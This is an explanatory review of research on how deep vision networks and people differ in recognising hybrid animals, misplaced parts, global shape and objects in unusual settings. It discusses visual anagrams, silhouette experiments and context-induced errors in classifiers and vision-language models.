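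For people, that point was always close to the middle. At one of the generator's medium settings it was 0.480, compared with 0.455 for a transformer and 0.419 for ResNet-50, so the classifiers needed less rabbit in the mixture than people did before they answered "rabbit". Most of the classifiers also switched answers more abruptly than people did. With elephants and rabbits, the classifiers were closer to the middle, but people were closer still. Transformers and convolutional networks behaved much alike, so the difference from people doesn't seem to come from one type of design.

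Being nearer to 0.5 doesn't make the people's boundary more correct than the classifiers', because 0.5 is the point halfway between two prompts, and a picture made from it need not be half duck and half rabbit. The gap between the two groups is more informative, since both judged the same pictures, but some of it may come from the formula. Suppose a classifier gives the rabbit labels an average of 0.01 and the duck labels an average of 0.005. The formula then gives "rabbit" a probability of 0.67, even though 96% of the classifier's total score went to labels for neither animal. A person who sees neither animal also has to guess, but there is no reason why that guess should follow the same ratio.

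### Detecting parts that don't belong

The networks described so far could not reject a picture as neither one animal nor the other. *Component-Based Out-of-Distribution Detection* adds this ability without retraining. A language model first lists the visible parts of each class, such as the body and handle of a cup. CLIP, a model that scores how well a picture matches a phrase, then helps locate each part and checks it separately. One score falls when a part doesn't look as it should for the class. Another falls when the parts look right but their layout doesn't match that of ordinary examples.

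The method reached an area under the curve of 94.2% on generated pictures of objects with a part in an impossible position. That is the chance that it scores a randomly chosen odd picture as odder than a randomly chosen ordinary one, so guessing would give 50%. The best existing method in the comparison reached 76.3%, and several were close to 50%. However, with the threshold set to accept 95% of the ordinary pictures, the method also accepted 46.4% of the odd ones.

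These pictures showed misplaced parts, not mixed species. The experiment closest to a hybrid test used real birds, and the task was to notice species that weren't on the list. A blue grosbeak looks very much like an indigo bunting except for some orange on its wings. The method located the bird's parts, detected that the wing didn't match a bunting's, and rejected the bird. A dog with a cat's head should be easier to reject, because a cat's head differs from a dog's far more than a grosbeak's wing differs from a bunting's, but the experiments didn't test this.

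### What a single label can show

One objection to much of this evidence is that a classifier that can give only one label can't answer "cat's head, dog's body", so any answer it gives will look like a failure. The objection is right for true hybrids, where neither "cat" nor an even split between "cat" and "dog" counts as an error.

The leopard-print sofa is unaffected, because it is still a sofa and the list had a label for it. People also had to give a single answer in the experiments with elephant-skinned cats (16 choices) and duck-rabbits (two choices), so the one-label rule alone can't explain why networks and people differed. The difference shows that they weighted the evidence differently, but the networks may still have detected the cat's outline.

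Splicing experiments don't need a correct answer, because they measure whether a known change alters the label. The network that scores each part of an image separately doesn't need one either, because a tester can see which class each part supports. Its results suggest that the final label is often the least informative thing to record. A tester with access to a classifier's inner layers could train one simple read-out for the head and another for the body, then check whether the two give different answers on a hybrid.

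Vision-language models can describe a mixture in words, so the objection doesn't apply to them. Hu and colleagues leave such models to future work, and the prompting experiments on shape and texture used surfaces rather than body parts.

None of the experiments in this section tests every combination of head, body and setting in photographs, as the invented example with eight kinds of picture did. Tomczyk and colleagues came closest, swapping parts in one experiment and replacing backgrounds in another, but they didn't combine the two, and their part swaps never passed through the layers nearest the network's input. The photographs of cat-headed dogs and dog-headed cats that psychologists showed to infants and adults in the 1990s would make a good starting point, since human responses to them already exist. A tester would need to add an unmixed cat and dog with the same kind of seam at the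 neck, and show each of the four animals both on a lawn and on the seabed.

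## Whether networks notice misplaced parts

Researchers can also move an animal's own parts to the wrong places. If a network gives the same answer for the ordinary animal and the rearranged one, it probably makes little use of the arrangement. Many of these tests use silhouettes, so the network can't identify the animal by its fur or colour. Psychologists concluded from these tests that networks ignore how an object's parts fit together. This was a fair description of the networks they tested, but some later networks do use the arrangement.

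### Shapes without their usual surface

*Deep convolutional networks do not classify based on global object shape* describes five experiments that Baker, Kellman and two co-authors ran on convolutional networks trained on ImageNet. In the first four, they changed or removed an object's normal surface but kept its overall shape. The table gives the results for VGG-19, the better of the two networks. An answer counts as right if the correct label was among the network's top five out of 1,000. People recognised the objects easily in all four forms.

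| Pictures | Number shown | Right label in the top five |
|---|---|---|
| Silhouettes filled with another object's texture | 40 | 8 |
| Glass figurines | 20 | 2 |
| Outline drawings | 40 | 2 |
| Black silhouettes | 40 | 20 |

Half of the textured silhouettes were animals, such as a camel filled with zebra stripes, and half were manufactured objects. The top five guesses included the right shape for seven of the manufactured objects but only one of the animals. The researchers suggest that a tool often has a distinctive section of outline, such as the claw of a hammer, while animals differ more in overall proportions, such as the length of the neck relative to the body.

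A later paper, *Configural relations in humans and deep convolutional neural networks*, summarises this experiment as showing that the networks relied on texture when it conflicted with shape. The results don't quite support that. VGG-19's top label matched the texture in four of the 40 pictures and the shape in five, so it usually matched neither. For an aeroplane filled with otter fur, its top three labels were hatchet, nail and hook. Texture did better than shape only when the researchers compared the scores of the two labels directly, and then in just 23 pictures.

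The glass figurines produced stranger answers, including "web site" for a goose and "chain" for a fox. VGG-19 had "grand piano" among its top five answers for one glass piano but for none of five others the researchers tried afterwards. It ranked "envelope" first or second for 14 of the 40 outline drawings, probably because photographs of envelopes also show thin dark lines on white.

Black silhouettes were much easier for the network, but its success depended on the colours. VGG-19 recognised 20 of the 40 silhouettes in black on white, nine in red on white and seven in white on black. Its top five guesses for the red cannon included "fire engine". It recognised only three of the same 40 silhouettes when they were reduced to outlines. People see the same shape in a silhouette and its outline, so a network that had extracted that shape should have done about equally well with both.

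### Scrambled silhouettes and sawtooth edges

In the fifth experiment, the researchers took six silhouettes that VGG-19 had recognised (a camel, a hammer, a microphone, a warplane, a shirt and a violin) and rearranged their parts, keeping most of the local contour intact. The network's top five labels still included the right one for every silhouette except the shirt, for which it gave "sweatshirt".

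Ten students viewed the same pictures for one second each, mixed with intact silhouettes, and wrote down what they saw. They named 97% of the intact objects but only about a quarter of the scrambled ones. (The paper's text gives 23%, but its percentages for the individual objects average 28%.) With unlimited time, they named 37% of the scrambled objects.

The network's higher score doesn't show that it saw the pictures better than the students did, because it had five guesses and they had one. One student also described the scrambled violin as pieces of a broken guitar, which is reasonable but doesn't count as correct. All the students pointed out that the scrambled objects weren't real examples of their kind, and the network had no label for that. The evidence that the network doesn't notice misplaced parts is that its answers hardly changed when the researchers moved them. The answers did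 change a little, and the probability of the right label was on average 2.3 times as high for the intact silhouettes. This could be a slight sensitivity to arrangement or the result of contours that the researchers damaged in moving the parts.

They then did the reverse, giving the six intact silhouettes sawtooth edges. Another ten students named 92% of them after one second and 97% with unlimited time. The right answer was never among VGG-19's top five guesses. Its guesses included poodles and curly-coated retrievers, presumably because the jagged edges looked like curly fur.

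The sawtooth result is weaker on its own than it looks, because the teeth both hide the true local contour and add a misleading one. A network could have information about the overall shape and still classify the image by the teeth. Baker and Kellman themselves described this latency problem. The scrambled silhouettes avoid it because only their arrangement is misleading, but there were only six, including one animal, and the researchers tested only one network on them.

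### Frankenstein silhouettes

Baker and James Elder followed this up in 2022 with Frankenstein silhouettes of animals. To make one, they cut a silhouette across the middle, flipped the lower half left to right and rejoined the halves. A left-facing bear keeps its head on the left, but its front legs end up under its rump. The result is still one connected shape with roughly the right contours, so it is a subtler test than the scrambled hammer or violin.

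According to York University, misplaced parts made the animals harder for people to recognise, but not for the networks. Baker and Elder also tried changing the networks' training and design to make them more like the brain. None of these changes made the networks sensitive to how the parts were arranged, and no network could predict which individual pictures people would get right or wrong. The two researchers suspected that networks would have to learn a wider range of tasks than naming categories.

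*Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* raises two objections to the method. Flipping half of a symmetrical shape changes nothing, so an owl facing the viewer would look much the same afterward. Black silhouettes can also hide small changes in configuration. Both are good reasons to use other kinds of pictures, but neither explains the main result. An owl that looks the same after the flip should be equally easy for people and networks, but people's accuracy fell.

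A related method removes detail from an outline gradually. It treats the outline as the path of a point moving around a closed curve and writes that path as a sum of waves:

z(t) = Σ_k c_k exp(2πikt)

Here t runs from 0 to 1 as the point goes once around the animal. Waves with a low frequency k give the broad form, such as a long body with a neck at one end, and high-frequency waves add small bumps such as ear tips. *Differential sensitivity of humans and deep networks to the amplitude and phase* used filtered animal silhouettes to compare 68 people with ResNet-50 and two transformers. It reports that people are much more sensitive than the networks to the low frequencies, so the difference isn't limited to convolutional networks.

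### Why a higher shape bias can mislead

If networks neglect overall shape, an obvious remedy is to train them to rely on it more, and many researchers have used shape bias to measure progress. But shape bias ignores answers that match neither the shape nor the texture, so a network's shape bias can rise without the network getting better at recognizing shapes.

Suppose that 200 of a network's answers match the shape and 700 match the texture, which gives a shape bias of 22%. After retraining, 200 still match the shape, but only 100 match the texture and the rest match neither. The shape bias rises to 67% only because the network has become worse at recognising textures.

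Even a real gain in shape matches doesn't require a network to use the arrangement of parts. For example, a network can detect the claw of a hammer, which is part of the hammer's shape, without registering where the handle is.

### How visual anagrams work

Doshi, Alvarez and their colleagues designed visual anagrams to measure directly how much networks use the arrangement of an image's parts. The same 16 tiles form a wolf in one arrangement and an elephant in another.

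The tiles come from a diffusion model, an image generator that starts from random noise and removes a little of it at each step, guided by a text prompt. To make an anagram, the program estimates the noise twice per step. The first estimate uses the unfinished picture as it is, with a prompt for a wolf. For the second, the program rearranges the tiles, uses a prompt for an elephant, and then puts the tiles of the estimate back in their original places. If z is the unfinished picture, P the rearrangement and P⁻¹ its reverse, the combined estimate is

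ε = ε(z, wolf) + P⁻¹ ε(Pz, elephant)

Removing this combined noise moves the picture towards a wolf in one order and towards an elephant in the other. All the prompts ask for a painting in black on a grey background, so surface appearance provides few clues about which animal is shown.

The test covers nine categories of object, and the score is the Configural Shape Score, or CSS:

CSS = (pairs with both pictures named correctly) / (all pairs)

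A network that relied only on which tiles were present would give both pictures the same label, so it could never get both right and would score zero. Guessing at random would score 1/9 × 1/9, or about 1.2%. The score also avoids the flaw in shape bias, because a wrong answer counts as wrong whatever it matches, so suppressing texture doesn't help.

Rearranging the tiles also brings different edges together, so a network might recognise the wolf from a small piece of contour that crosses a seam, without using the overall arrangement. Doshi and colleagues checked this with BagNets, convolutional networks that can combine information only within patches of 9, 17 or 33 pixels. The largest of them labels 61% of ImageNet photographs correctly, but the three scored 2.8%, 1.4% and 5.5% on the anagrams. Cues at the seams therefore help very little if a network can't combine information across larger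 areas.

A low score is harder to interpret than a high one. The pictures look like paintings, and a network trained on photographs may fail to recognise a painted wolf even if it represents the arrangement well. The network must also get both pictures right, so if it named each one correctly half the time, and its errors were independent, its CSS would be only 25%.

### Which networks recognise both pictures

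The researchers tested 86 trained networks, including these six:

| Network | Design and training | CSS |
|---|---|---|
| BagNet, 33-pixel patches | Convolutional, trained on labels | 5.5% |
| ResNet-50 | Convolutional, trained on labels | 16.7% |
| ViT-B/16 | Transformer, trained on labels | 23.6% |
| DINOv2-B/14 | Transformer, trained without labels | 61.1% |
| SigLIP ViT-B/16 | Transformer, trained to match pictures with text | 77.8% |
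| EVA-CLIP G/14 | Transformer, trained to match pictures with text | 77.8% |

All these scores are multiples of 1/72, as they would be if the test had one anagram for each ordered pair of the nine categories. With 72 pairs, the standard error of a score near 78% is about five percentage points. Small differences between networks therefore mean little, but chance can't explain a gap as wide as that between ViT-B/16 and SigLIP. The two have similar accuracy on ImageNet, at 76.4% and 75.0% respectively.

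The high-scoring networks had all been trained to do something other than choose a label from a list. This fits Baker and Elder's suspicion that naming categories was too narrow a task, but it doesn't prove them right, because the training images differed too. For example, SigLIP has probably seen many more paintings than a network trained only on ImageNet.

Besides training on restyled pictures, Doshi and colleagues tested two other ways of raising shape bias. Adversarial training uses pictures with small changes chosen to fool the network, and larger changes led to higher shape bias. The other method, which passes on only the strongest responses in each layer, also raised shape bias. Neither raised CSS by a comparable amount. Across all the networks, the correlation between shape bias and CSS was 0.64, so each accounts for about 41% of the variation in the other.

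The researchers also used 60 sets of pictures to test what made two pictures similar in a network's internal representation. In the last layers of EVA-CLIP, two wolves made of different tiles were more alike than a wolf and an elephant made of the same tiles, and sharing tiles no longer made any difference. In ResNet-50, pictures with the same tiles remained more alike through the final layer. This comparison helps with the problem of painted wolves, because if ResNet-50 had represented the arrangement and only failed to label the painting correctly, its last layers should have looked more like EVA-CLIP's.

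### Cutting the long-range connections

In a transformer, information passes between distant parts of a picture through self-attention, so researchers can block some of these connections and observe the effect. Doshi and colleagues did this with DINOv2-B/14, which divides a picture into a 16-by-16 grid of patches. In one layer at a time, they let each patch draw only on patches within one or two steps of it, counting horizontally and vertically. In the opposite condition, each patch could draw only on patches further away.

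Allowing only nearby connections in the middle layers greatly lowered the score, while allowing only distant ones had almost no effect. The restriction to nearby connections mattered much less in the early and late layers, which suggests that the network first represents each patch more or less locally and then revises that representation using the rest of the picture. In the middle layers, a patch that looks like dark fur could come to be represented as part of a wolf's ear or an elephant's foot, depending on what else is in the picture.

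The restriction to patches within two steps leaves at most 13 of the 256 patches to draw on, while the opposite condition leaves at least 243. Part of the damage may therefore come from having so few patches, whatever their distance. A fairer test would compare 13 nearby patches with 13 distant ones. But the restriction to nearby patches changed less in ViT-B/16, which scored poorly on the anagrams. If a shortage of patches were the whole explanation, the restriction should have affected the two networks more equally.

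Doshi and colleagues also found that a network's anagram score predicted its resistance to visual noise better (a correlation of 0.81) than its shape bias did (0.62). Using the arrangement of parts therefore seems to go with a more general ability than skill at one kind of puzzle, although the best-trained networks may simply do well at everything.

### Evidence of a remaining gap

Three studies published or presented in 2026 found that people still recognise shape better than networks do. The studies test different things, and only one comes close to testing the arrangement of parts.

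The largest study, *Contour integration in humans and CNNs* (Herzog, Lonnqvist and colleagues, 2026), compared 50 people with 1,038 networks. It used pictures of objects from 12 everyday categories, such as bananas and shovels, and broke their contours into short pieces. The full paper, *Contour Integration Underlies Human-Like Vision* (2025), describes 20 conditions: the original colour pictures, versions reduced to contours, and two kinds of fragmented contours at nine levels each. With 35% of the fragments in place, people still named half of the objects, compared with 8% by guessing.

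Most of the networks were barely above chance on the fragmented pictures. According to the full paper, the exceptions were networks trained on very large collections, which began to approach human performance, but Herzog and colleagues describe all the networks as far below people. An anagram tile can contain a good deal of recognisable contour, whereas a short stroke gives almost no information about its object. To recognise a shovel from a few dozen strokes, a network has to work out which ones continue each other across the gaps, and it could be unable to do this even if it can put 16 large tiles together correctly.

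A study led by Biyu He of New York University appeared in *iScience* in September. According to Südostschweiz's *KI hat gravierende Schwächen beim Erkennen von Formen* (2026), He, the first author Mugihiko Kato and their colleagues compared people with more than 200 networks of many designs, using 240 altered pictures from 48 everyday categories. Some pictures were plain black silhouettes, some were patches of texture with no outline, and others were filled with many small copies of an object, which kept its inner details but destroyed its overall outline. No network matched the human pattern across all the conditions, and the networks did worse than people whenever recognition depended on the silhouette alone.

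This shows that the gap is not confined to a few old designs, but it is weaker evidence about misplaced parts, because nobody moved a leg or a head in these pictures. A network can also do badly on silhouettes because solid black objects are unfamiliar, as the red and white silhouettes of 2018 suggest. The reported causes don't settle the matter either. *200 AI Models Share One Surprising Blind Spot* (Voss, 2026) presents the study as evidence of a structural fault that more data won't fix, but its leading hypothesis is that the fault comes from training on large collections of photographs, in which case different training might help.

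Baker and colleagues studied the shape information in shading and other depth cues, which silhouettes leave out. They replaced the textures on three-dimensional computer models of objects and made 120,000 pictures from many viewpoints, with and without these cues. When only the outer contour was visible, five leading networks named the shape in 35% of the pictures and the texture in 27%. People named the shape in 87% and the texture in 56%.

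The two tests differed because the researchers told people whether to name the shape or the texture but gave the networks no instruction. Baker and colleagues reply that people's accuracy for shape alone was higher than the networks' for shape and texture combined. This is a good answer about ability but not about preference, since people couldn't choose which to name.

The same figures show that two groups can have similar shape biases even when one names far more shapes correctly. The networks' shape bias is 35/(35 + 27), or 56%, and the same calculation for humans gives 87/(87 + 56), or 61%. These ratios differ by only five points, while the shares of shapes correctly named differ by 52 points.

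Depth cues helped both people and networks, but they helped people most when the object appeared from an unusual angle and networks most when the angle was common. People seem to use shading to work out an unfamiliar view, while shading may help networks mainly because it makes a picture look more like the photographs they were trained on.

Other recent networks have matched people on a test of three-dimensional shape perception. The networks in *Human-level 3D shape perception emerges from multi-view learning* were trained on sequences of pictures taken from different positions, together with information about how the viewer had moved. On an existing test that involves picking the odd one out among pictures of objects, they were as accurate as 350 people, without any training on the task. Standard networks do considerably worse than people on this test. This is further evidence that training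 matters a great deal, though a network that can match an object across viewpoints may still miss that its parts are in the wrong order.

### How far the conclusion of 2022 still holds

Baker and Elder's conclusion has held up well for the kind of network they tested. ResNet-50 scored 16.7% on the anagrams, and its final layer still grouped pictures by their tiles. Restyled pictures, adversarial training and sparser responses made little difference. Kayyam can fairly cite these results as evidence that feed-forward convolutional networks have a lasting problem with shape. But the results are equally consistent with a problem in training on labels, because ViT-B/16, which is not convolutional, scored only 23.6%.

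The conclusion is wrong as a claim about deep networks in general. SigLIP, EVA-CLIP and DINOv2 could not have scored between 61% and 78% without using the arrangement of the tiles. All three were available by 2025, so the general claim was out of date before the large comparisons of 2026. Those comparisons show that people are still better at recognising objects from silhouettes and broken contours, but this is a difference in degree and doesn't imply that the best networks are insensitive to arrangement.

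A narrower version of the 2022 result may still apply to the high-scoring networks. Every anagram forms a familiar object in both orders, so a network can succeed by choosing the category that best fits the whole picture. A Frankenstein bear fits no category well, so a network that uses arrangement might rate it as less bear-like than an ordinary bear and still label it "bear" because every other label fits even worse.

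The most direct test would be to show Frankenstein silhouettes to SigLIP and DINOv2 and measure how far the score for the right animal falls, even when the label stays the same. A fall like the one in people's accuracy would show that these networks detect the misplaced legs. If the score hardly changed, their success with anagrams would have to come from matching whole pictures to familiar categories, and they could still fail to detect that a dog's head is at the wrong end of its body.

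## How an unfamiliar setting changes recognition

An animal with all its parts in the right places can still be hard to recognise if it appears somewhere unexpected. In *Visual Concepts and Compositional Voting*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2017) pasted a guitar into a picture of a monkey in the jungle, and a deep network labelled the monkey a human and the guitar a bird. When they pasted in a motorbike or a bicycle instead, the network again labelled the monkey a human, and it labelled the bicycle's handlebar a bird.

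### Why the monkey became a human and the guitar a bird

A setting includes other objects as well as the background, so the guitar is part of the monkey's setting and the jungle is part of the guitar's. Wang and colleagues presume that both errors came from the combinations that the network had and hadn't seen in training. Bayes' rule shows how such experience can outweigh what the object itself looks like. If the object's appearance and its setting provide independent evidence, then

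odds of human over monkey = (how much better the pixels fit a human) × (how many humans per monkey appear in such settings)

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the monkey's pixels fit a monkey 20 times better than a human, but that photographs with a guitar show 1,000 humans for every monkey. The odds are then 1/20 × 1,000, or 50 to 1 in favour of a human. Similarly, if the guitar's pixels fit a guitar 20 times better than a bird, but jungle photographs show 1,000 birds for every guitar, the odds are 50 to 1 in favour of a bird. Training on such photographs pushes a network's scores towards these odds, although the network doesn't calculate them explicitly.

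Both errors follow from what usually appears together, but they are inconsistent with each other. A guitar is a reason to expect a human, but the network labelled the guitar a bird, and a bird in a jungle is no reason to label a monkey as human. A system that required one consistent interpretation of the scene could not have made both errors. The network seems to have counted guitar-like features as evidence for "human" while labelling the same features "bird".

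The guitar also covers part of the monkey, so it may have hidden evidence that the network needed. Wang and colleagues didn't test their explanation against this one. Covering the same pixels with a plain grey shape would have helped to distinguish the two explanations.

### An elephant in a living room

In *The Elephant in the Room*, Rosenfeld, Zemel and Tsotsos (2018) cut an elephant out of one photograph, pasted it at a series of positions in a photograph of a living room, and ran an object detector on each version. A detector draws a box around each object it finds and gives the box a label and a confidence score.

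The detector missed the elephant at many positions and labelled it a chair at one. The elephant also changed the labels of other objects, such as a chair that the detector then labelled a couch. Even objects that the elephant didn't touch could change label or go undetected, and the detector missed a cup and a book that it had found in the original image.

Similar errors appeared outside the living room scene. The researchers also picked pairs of photographs at random, pasted an object from one onto the other, and shifted it in small steps, which produced about a thousand pictures for a typical pair. In one photograph of hot dogs, adding a keyboard made the strongest detector label a partly covered hot dog as both a sandwich and a doughnut. When the keyboard was in a different position, the detector labeled another hot dog as a teddy bear.

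To measure how common such changes were, Rosenfeld and colleagues matched the boxes in each altered picture with those in the original, using 29 images. They counted a position of the pasted object as affected if the average overlap between matching boxes fell below a threshold. With a threshold of one half, 20.6% of positions were affected. This fell to 6.7% when the researchers left out positions where the pasted object covered more than a fifth of any original box, and to 4.5% when they left out every position where it overlapped a box at all. Most of the disruption therefore came from the pasted object covering other objects, but some occurred without any overlap.

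Detectors usually propose many overlapping boxes and keep the one with the highest score. If the elephant hides the object in that box, another can replace it, which can affect more boxes in turn. The elephant can therefore change detections far from it even if the detector has no expectations about what belongs in a living room. The pasted edges may also contribute.

The researchers think the main cause is that features from neighbouring objects get mixed together. In their example, a detector labelled a partly visible cat as a zebra. The label stayed the same when they blanked out everything outside the cat's box, but it changed to "cat" when they also blanked out the pixels inside the box that didn't belong to the cat. Filling the area outside the box with random noise then changed the label to "dog". Noise contains no objects that usually appear with dogs, so the detector having learned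 which objects appear together can't easily explain this last change.

They also copied objects to new positions within the same photograph, which avoids unfamiliar pairs of objects, but the errors continued. For example, the model identified the foot of a copied cow as a remote control when it was near a television. This error looks more like an effect of learned co-occurrence, so both causes may contribute.

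### How much people rely on the setting

Neither the monkey nor the elephant experiment had human participants. *Putting visual object recognition in context* (Zhang, Tseng and Kreiman, 2019) reports ten experiments with 80 people each, using 2,259 photographs of objects from 55 categories. A box first showed where the object would appear. The picture then appeared, for a fifth of a second in most experiments, and the person typed one word to name the object.

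When people saw only the object and the small rectangle around it, they correctly named 14% of the smallest objects and 67% of the largest. Showing the whole photograph made their accuracy 4.7 times as high for the smallest objects but only 1.1 times as high for the largest. The researchers' network, CATNet, processes a close-up of the object and the whole picture separately before combining them. Seeing the whole photograph made its accuracy 2.5 times as high for the smallest objects and 1.05 times as high for the largest.

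People benefited from the setting even without seeing it in detail. Moderately blurring it didn't reduce the benefit, nor did cutting the picture into four pieces and rearranging them with the object kept in place. Cutting it into 16 pieces reduced the benefit for people, while CATNet's accuracy fell clearly only with 64. Replacing the setting with a texture that had similar low-level statistics didn't help people at all, so the benefit depended on recognisable content. Seeing the setting alone for 25 milliseconds before the object appeared was enough to improve accuracy.

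Zhang and colleagues then pasted objects into other photographs. The new photograph had originally contained an object of the same category in the matching condition, and one of a different category in the mismatched condition. In *When Pigs Fly* (2021), Bomatter, Zhang and colleagues later tested more networks on these pictures, including their own, CRTNet. The table shows the accuracy they report for objects about 4 degrees across, roughly twice the width of a thumb at arm's length.

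| Who or what answered | Original photograph | Object alone | Matching setting | Mismatched setting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 78.9% | 62.0% | 66.0% | 38.8% |
| CRTNet | 91.5% | 76.6% | 87.3% | 51.1% |
| CATNet | 72.8% | 38.9% | 71.2% | 24.5% |
| DenseNet | 67.1% | 67.1% | 62.3% | 55.4% |

People did much worse with a mismatched setting than with hardly any setting, so an odd setting misleads them too. Both kinds of pasted picture have seams, so the difference between them is the best measure of the setting's effect. That difference was 27 points for people, 36 for CRTNet and 47 for CATNet. For objects about twice as wide, the differences were 12, 21 and 31 points.

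DenseNet lost only 7 points at the smaller of these sizes because it uses little more than the object itself, which makes it hard to mislead with an unfamiliar setting. But it also misses useful information in the setting, so it scored only 13.1% on tiny objects in their original photographs, compared with 56.0% for people.

People saw the images only very briefly. Rosenfeld and colleagues note that people can recognise objects out of context but need more time, so a longer look would probably have reduced their loss of accuracy. People could also type any word, while the networks chose from a list of 55 categories, so each group's loss of accuracy is more informative than its overall accuracy.

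### Breaking one expectation at a time

An object pasted into the wrong photograph may be in an unlikely place, at an unlikely size and floating in the air, all at the same time. For their own collection, Bomatter and colleagues used a program that draws furnished homes in three dimensions, so they could introduce each of these oddities separately and without visible seams. The collection has 15,773 pictures of objects from 36 categories.

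The researchers made objects defy gravity by raising them 25 centimetres so that nothing supported them. They created unlikely combinations by asking four people where each object would normally be, then putting it somewhere else, such as a microwave in a bathroom. They changed relative size by making the object two, three or four times as large and leaving the rest of the room unchanged. They combined the first two changes by placing objects halfway up walls, windows or doorways in rooms where those objects don't usually appear. For comparison, they drew each object in its normal place and also surrounded by plain grey or random dots.

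All the changes lowered people's accuracy relative to normal rooms. The size result is the most surprising, because larger objects are usually easier to recognise. Small objects that floated were slightly harder to name than the same objects with no setting, and small objects that also appeared in the wrong place were much harder.

CRTNet also lost accuracy with each change, and its results across 12 combinations of setting and object size had a correlation of 0.89 with people's. A version that relied only on the object had the same correlation, so this figure doesn't show that CRTNet used the setting as people did. The agreement may come largely from small objects being harder for both people and models.

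Ordinary photographs of unusual scenes lowered accuracy less. On web photographs of subjects such as a dog riding a bike, CRTNet was only slightly less accurate than on normal photographs. These photographs have no pasted edges, but they differed from the normal ones in their objects as well as their settings.

### When relying on the setting is a fault

Yuille and Liu describe the monkey and elephant errors as over-sensitivity to context. They write that people can use context when it helps and ignore it when it doesn't. But the experiments with pasted objects show that context can mislead people too, at least when they only glimpse the image. Relying on the setting also isn't a fault in itself, since it more than quadrupled people's accuracy with tiny objects.

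Bayes' rule gives a more useful standard, which is that the setting should have less influence as the view of the object gets clearer. In the invented example, the monkey's pixels favoured "monkey" by only 20 to 1, so the guitar determined the answer. If a clear view favoured "monkey" by 100,000 to 1, the same guitar would leave the odds at 100 to 1 for a monkey. A single wrong label doesn't show whether a network broke this rule, because the network may have extracted only weak evidence from the object.

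Results across several object sizes are more informative. When objects grew from about 4 to 8 degrees, the cost of a mismatched setting fell by about 15 points for both people and CRTNet. CRTNet has a mechanism for this. It makes one prediction from the object alone and another from the object and setting together, then estimates its confidence p in the first:

final scores = p × (scores from the object) + (1 − p) × (scores from both)

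When p is close to 1, the setting hardly matters. CRTNet lost more accuracy than people did at both sizes, so it may give the setting too much weight. But it adjusts that weight in the right direction.

Even a correct calculation can give the wrong answer if it is based on frequencies that don't hold where the system is used. The setting is then a shortcut, as grass is for a classifier that relies on it to identify cows.

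The harm an error could do matters too. Yuille and Liu point out that the pictures used to train self-driving cars almost never show a baby sitting in the road. Even if a small shape on the road is usually a bag, a system that acted on that guess could be dangerous.

The clearest fault is reporting an object that is not in the picture. *Partition-Aware Unlearning for Removing Spurious Correlations in Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) tested this with pictures that showed only a background, pictures with the object digitally erased, and pictures that contained only things associated with it. The model initially reported the missing object in 61.2%, 64.8% and 56.0% of cases, respectively. Further training to remove these associations lowered the rates to between 12% and 23%. The paper also warns that context can sometimes help recognition, so removing all its influence could be harmful.

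### Animals against unusual backgrounds

CounterAnimal uses real photographs of 45 kinds of animal instead of pasting animals onto new backgrounds. Wang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *A Sober Look at the Robustness of CLIPs to Spurious Features*, took the photographs from the nature website iNaturalist and labelled their backgrounds by hand. They had CLIP choose the name that best matched each picture, and for each animal they kept one background on which a particular version of CLIP did well and another on which it did badly. That version identified 97.6% of polar bears on snow but 70.9% on grass, and 87.8% of vultures in the sky but 41.8% in trees.

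Selecting backgrounds this way exaggerates the drop in accuracy for the version that guided the selection, which fell from 67.1% to 37.0% over the whole collection. The results for other models are fairer. A larger version of CLIP from OpenAI fell from 85.4% to 70.3%, and another CLIP model of the same size, trained on carefully filtered data, fell from 89.3% to 79.9%. Training on more pictures didn't reliably reduce the drop. The early vision-language model LLaVA-1.5 fell from 40.1% to 30.1%, even though it had only 20 labels to choose from.

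The best classifiers trained on ImageNet lost only about 8 points. Wang, Lin and colleagues conclude that CLIP learned associations from web pictures, and that these associations matter less to ImageNet classifiers. However, the old classifier AlexNet lost 20 points. Since such different networks all do worse on the same photographs, the animals in them may be harder to see.

Agarwal, Karanam and Gandhi (2025), in *Concept Regions Matter*, argue that this is mostly what happened. For instance, flamingos may have different poses in the two sets of photographs. *Are We Done with Object-Centric Learning?* (2025) also concludes that the background can't explain the whole gap for some versions of CLIP.

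Agarwal and colleagues looked for the parts of a picture that led to an error by grouping similar patches, blocking one group at a time and measuring how much the match with the chosen label fell. They attributed the error to the background if the patches that mattered were mostly outside the animal. CLIP misidentified 32.1% of the photographs with easy backgrounds and 46.6% of those with hard ones, but they attributed similar shares of these errors to the background (6.2% and 7.3%). Errors attributed to the background therefore rose from about 2.0% of the easy photographs to 3.4% of the hard ones, which explains only a tenth of the gap in error rates. Most errors were confusions between similar animals, such as a jaguar labelled a cheetah.

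This method may underestimate the effect of the background. Under Bayes' rule, the setting has the most influence when two species look alike, because a small contribution from the background can then decide between them. The important patches would still be mostly on the animal, so the method would attribute the error to the animal.

Changing the background of the same photograph is a better test. In an older version of this test, which used cut-out birds, CLIP correctly sorted 88.3% of waterbirds on a water background but only 70.1% on land, according to *Perceptual Grouping in Contrastive Vision-Language Models* (2022). Agarwal and colleagues used an image-editing program to place objects from 33 ImageNet classes, including animals and vehicles, in 20 settings, such as a beach and a kitchen. CLIP's accuracy fell by 23.8 points on average. It hardly changed for some classes but fell by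 more than 50 points for others.

The editing program seems to have left the objects largely intact, since people rated it 4.86 out of 5 on average for preserving them, according to the supplement to *Concept Regions Matter* (2026). But the researchers compared the edited pictures with unedited originals, so some of the loss may come from the editing itself, as it did when Xiao and colleagues pasted objects onto backgrounds of the same class.

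The best of 18 CLIP-type models identified 65.2% of the objects in new settings. When the researchers also made the objects smaller, its accuracy fell to 39.3%, and the share of errors attributed to the background rose from 15.9% to 30.4%. Like people, these models rely more on the setting when the object is small.

### Whether newer models still make these errors

Vision-language models can answer questions about a scene, so testers can ask about an unexpected object without editing the picture. *ORIC* (Li, Ling and colleagues, 2025) started with 50 yes/no questions about ordinary photographs, such as whether a picture of a baseball field contains a bat. It then kept the photographs and the right answers but changed the object in the question, asking, for example, about a vehicle that was present at the baseball field and a sheep that was absent from a field with a cow.

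OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 100 out of 100 on the original questions and 61 on the new ones. The score averages performance on "yes" and "no" questions, and random guessing would give about 50. Three smaller models scored between 96 and 98 on the original questions and about 58 on the new ones. GPT-5 also overlooked a train in an office and reported a ball on a baseball field that had none.

The unfamiliar combinations may not explain all of the fall in scores. Even in the same photograph, a vehicle behind a baseball field may be much less visible than a bat. A model that reports a sheep may also have mistaken the cow for one. With only 50 questions, the exact scores are uncertain.

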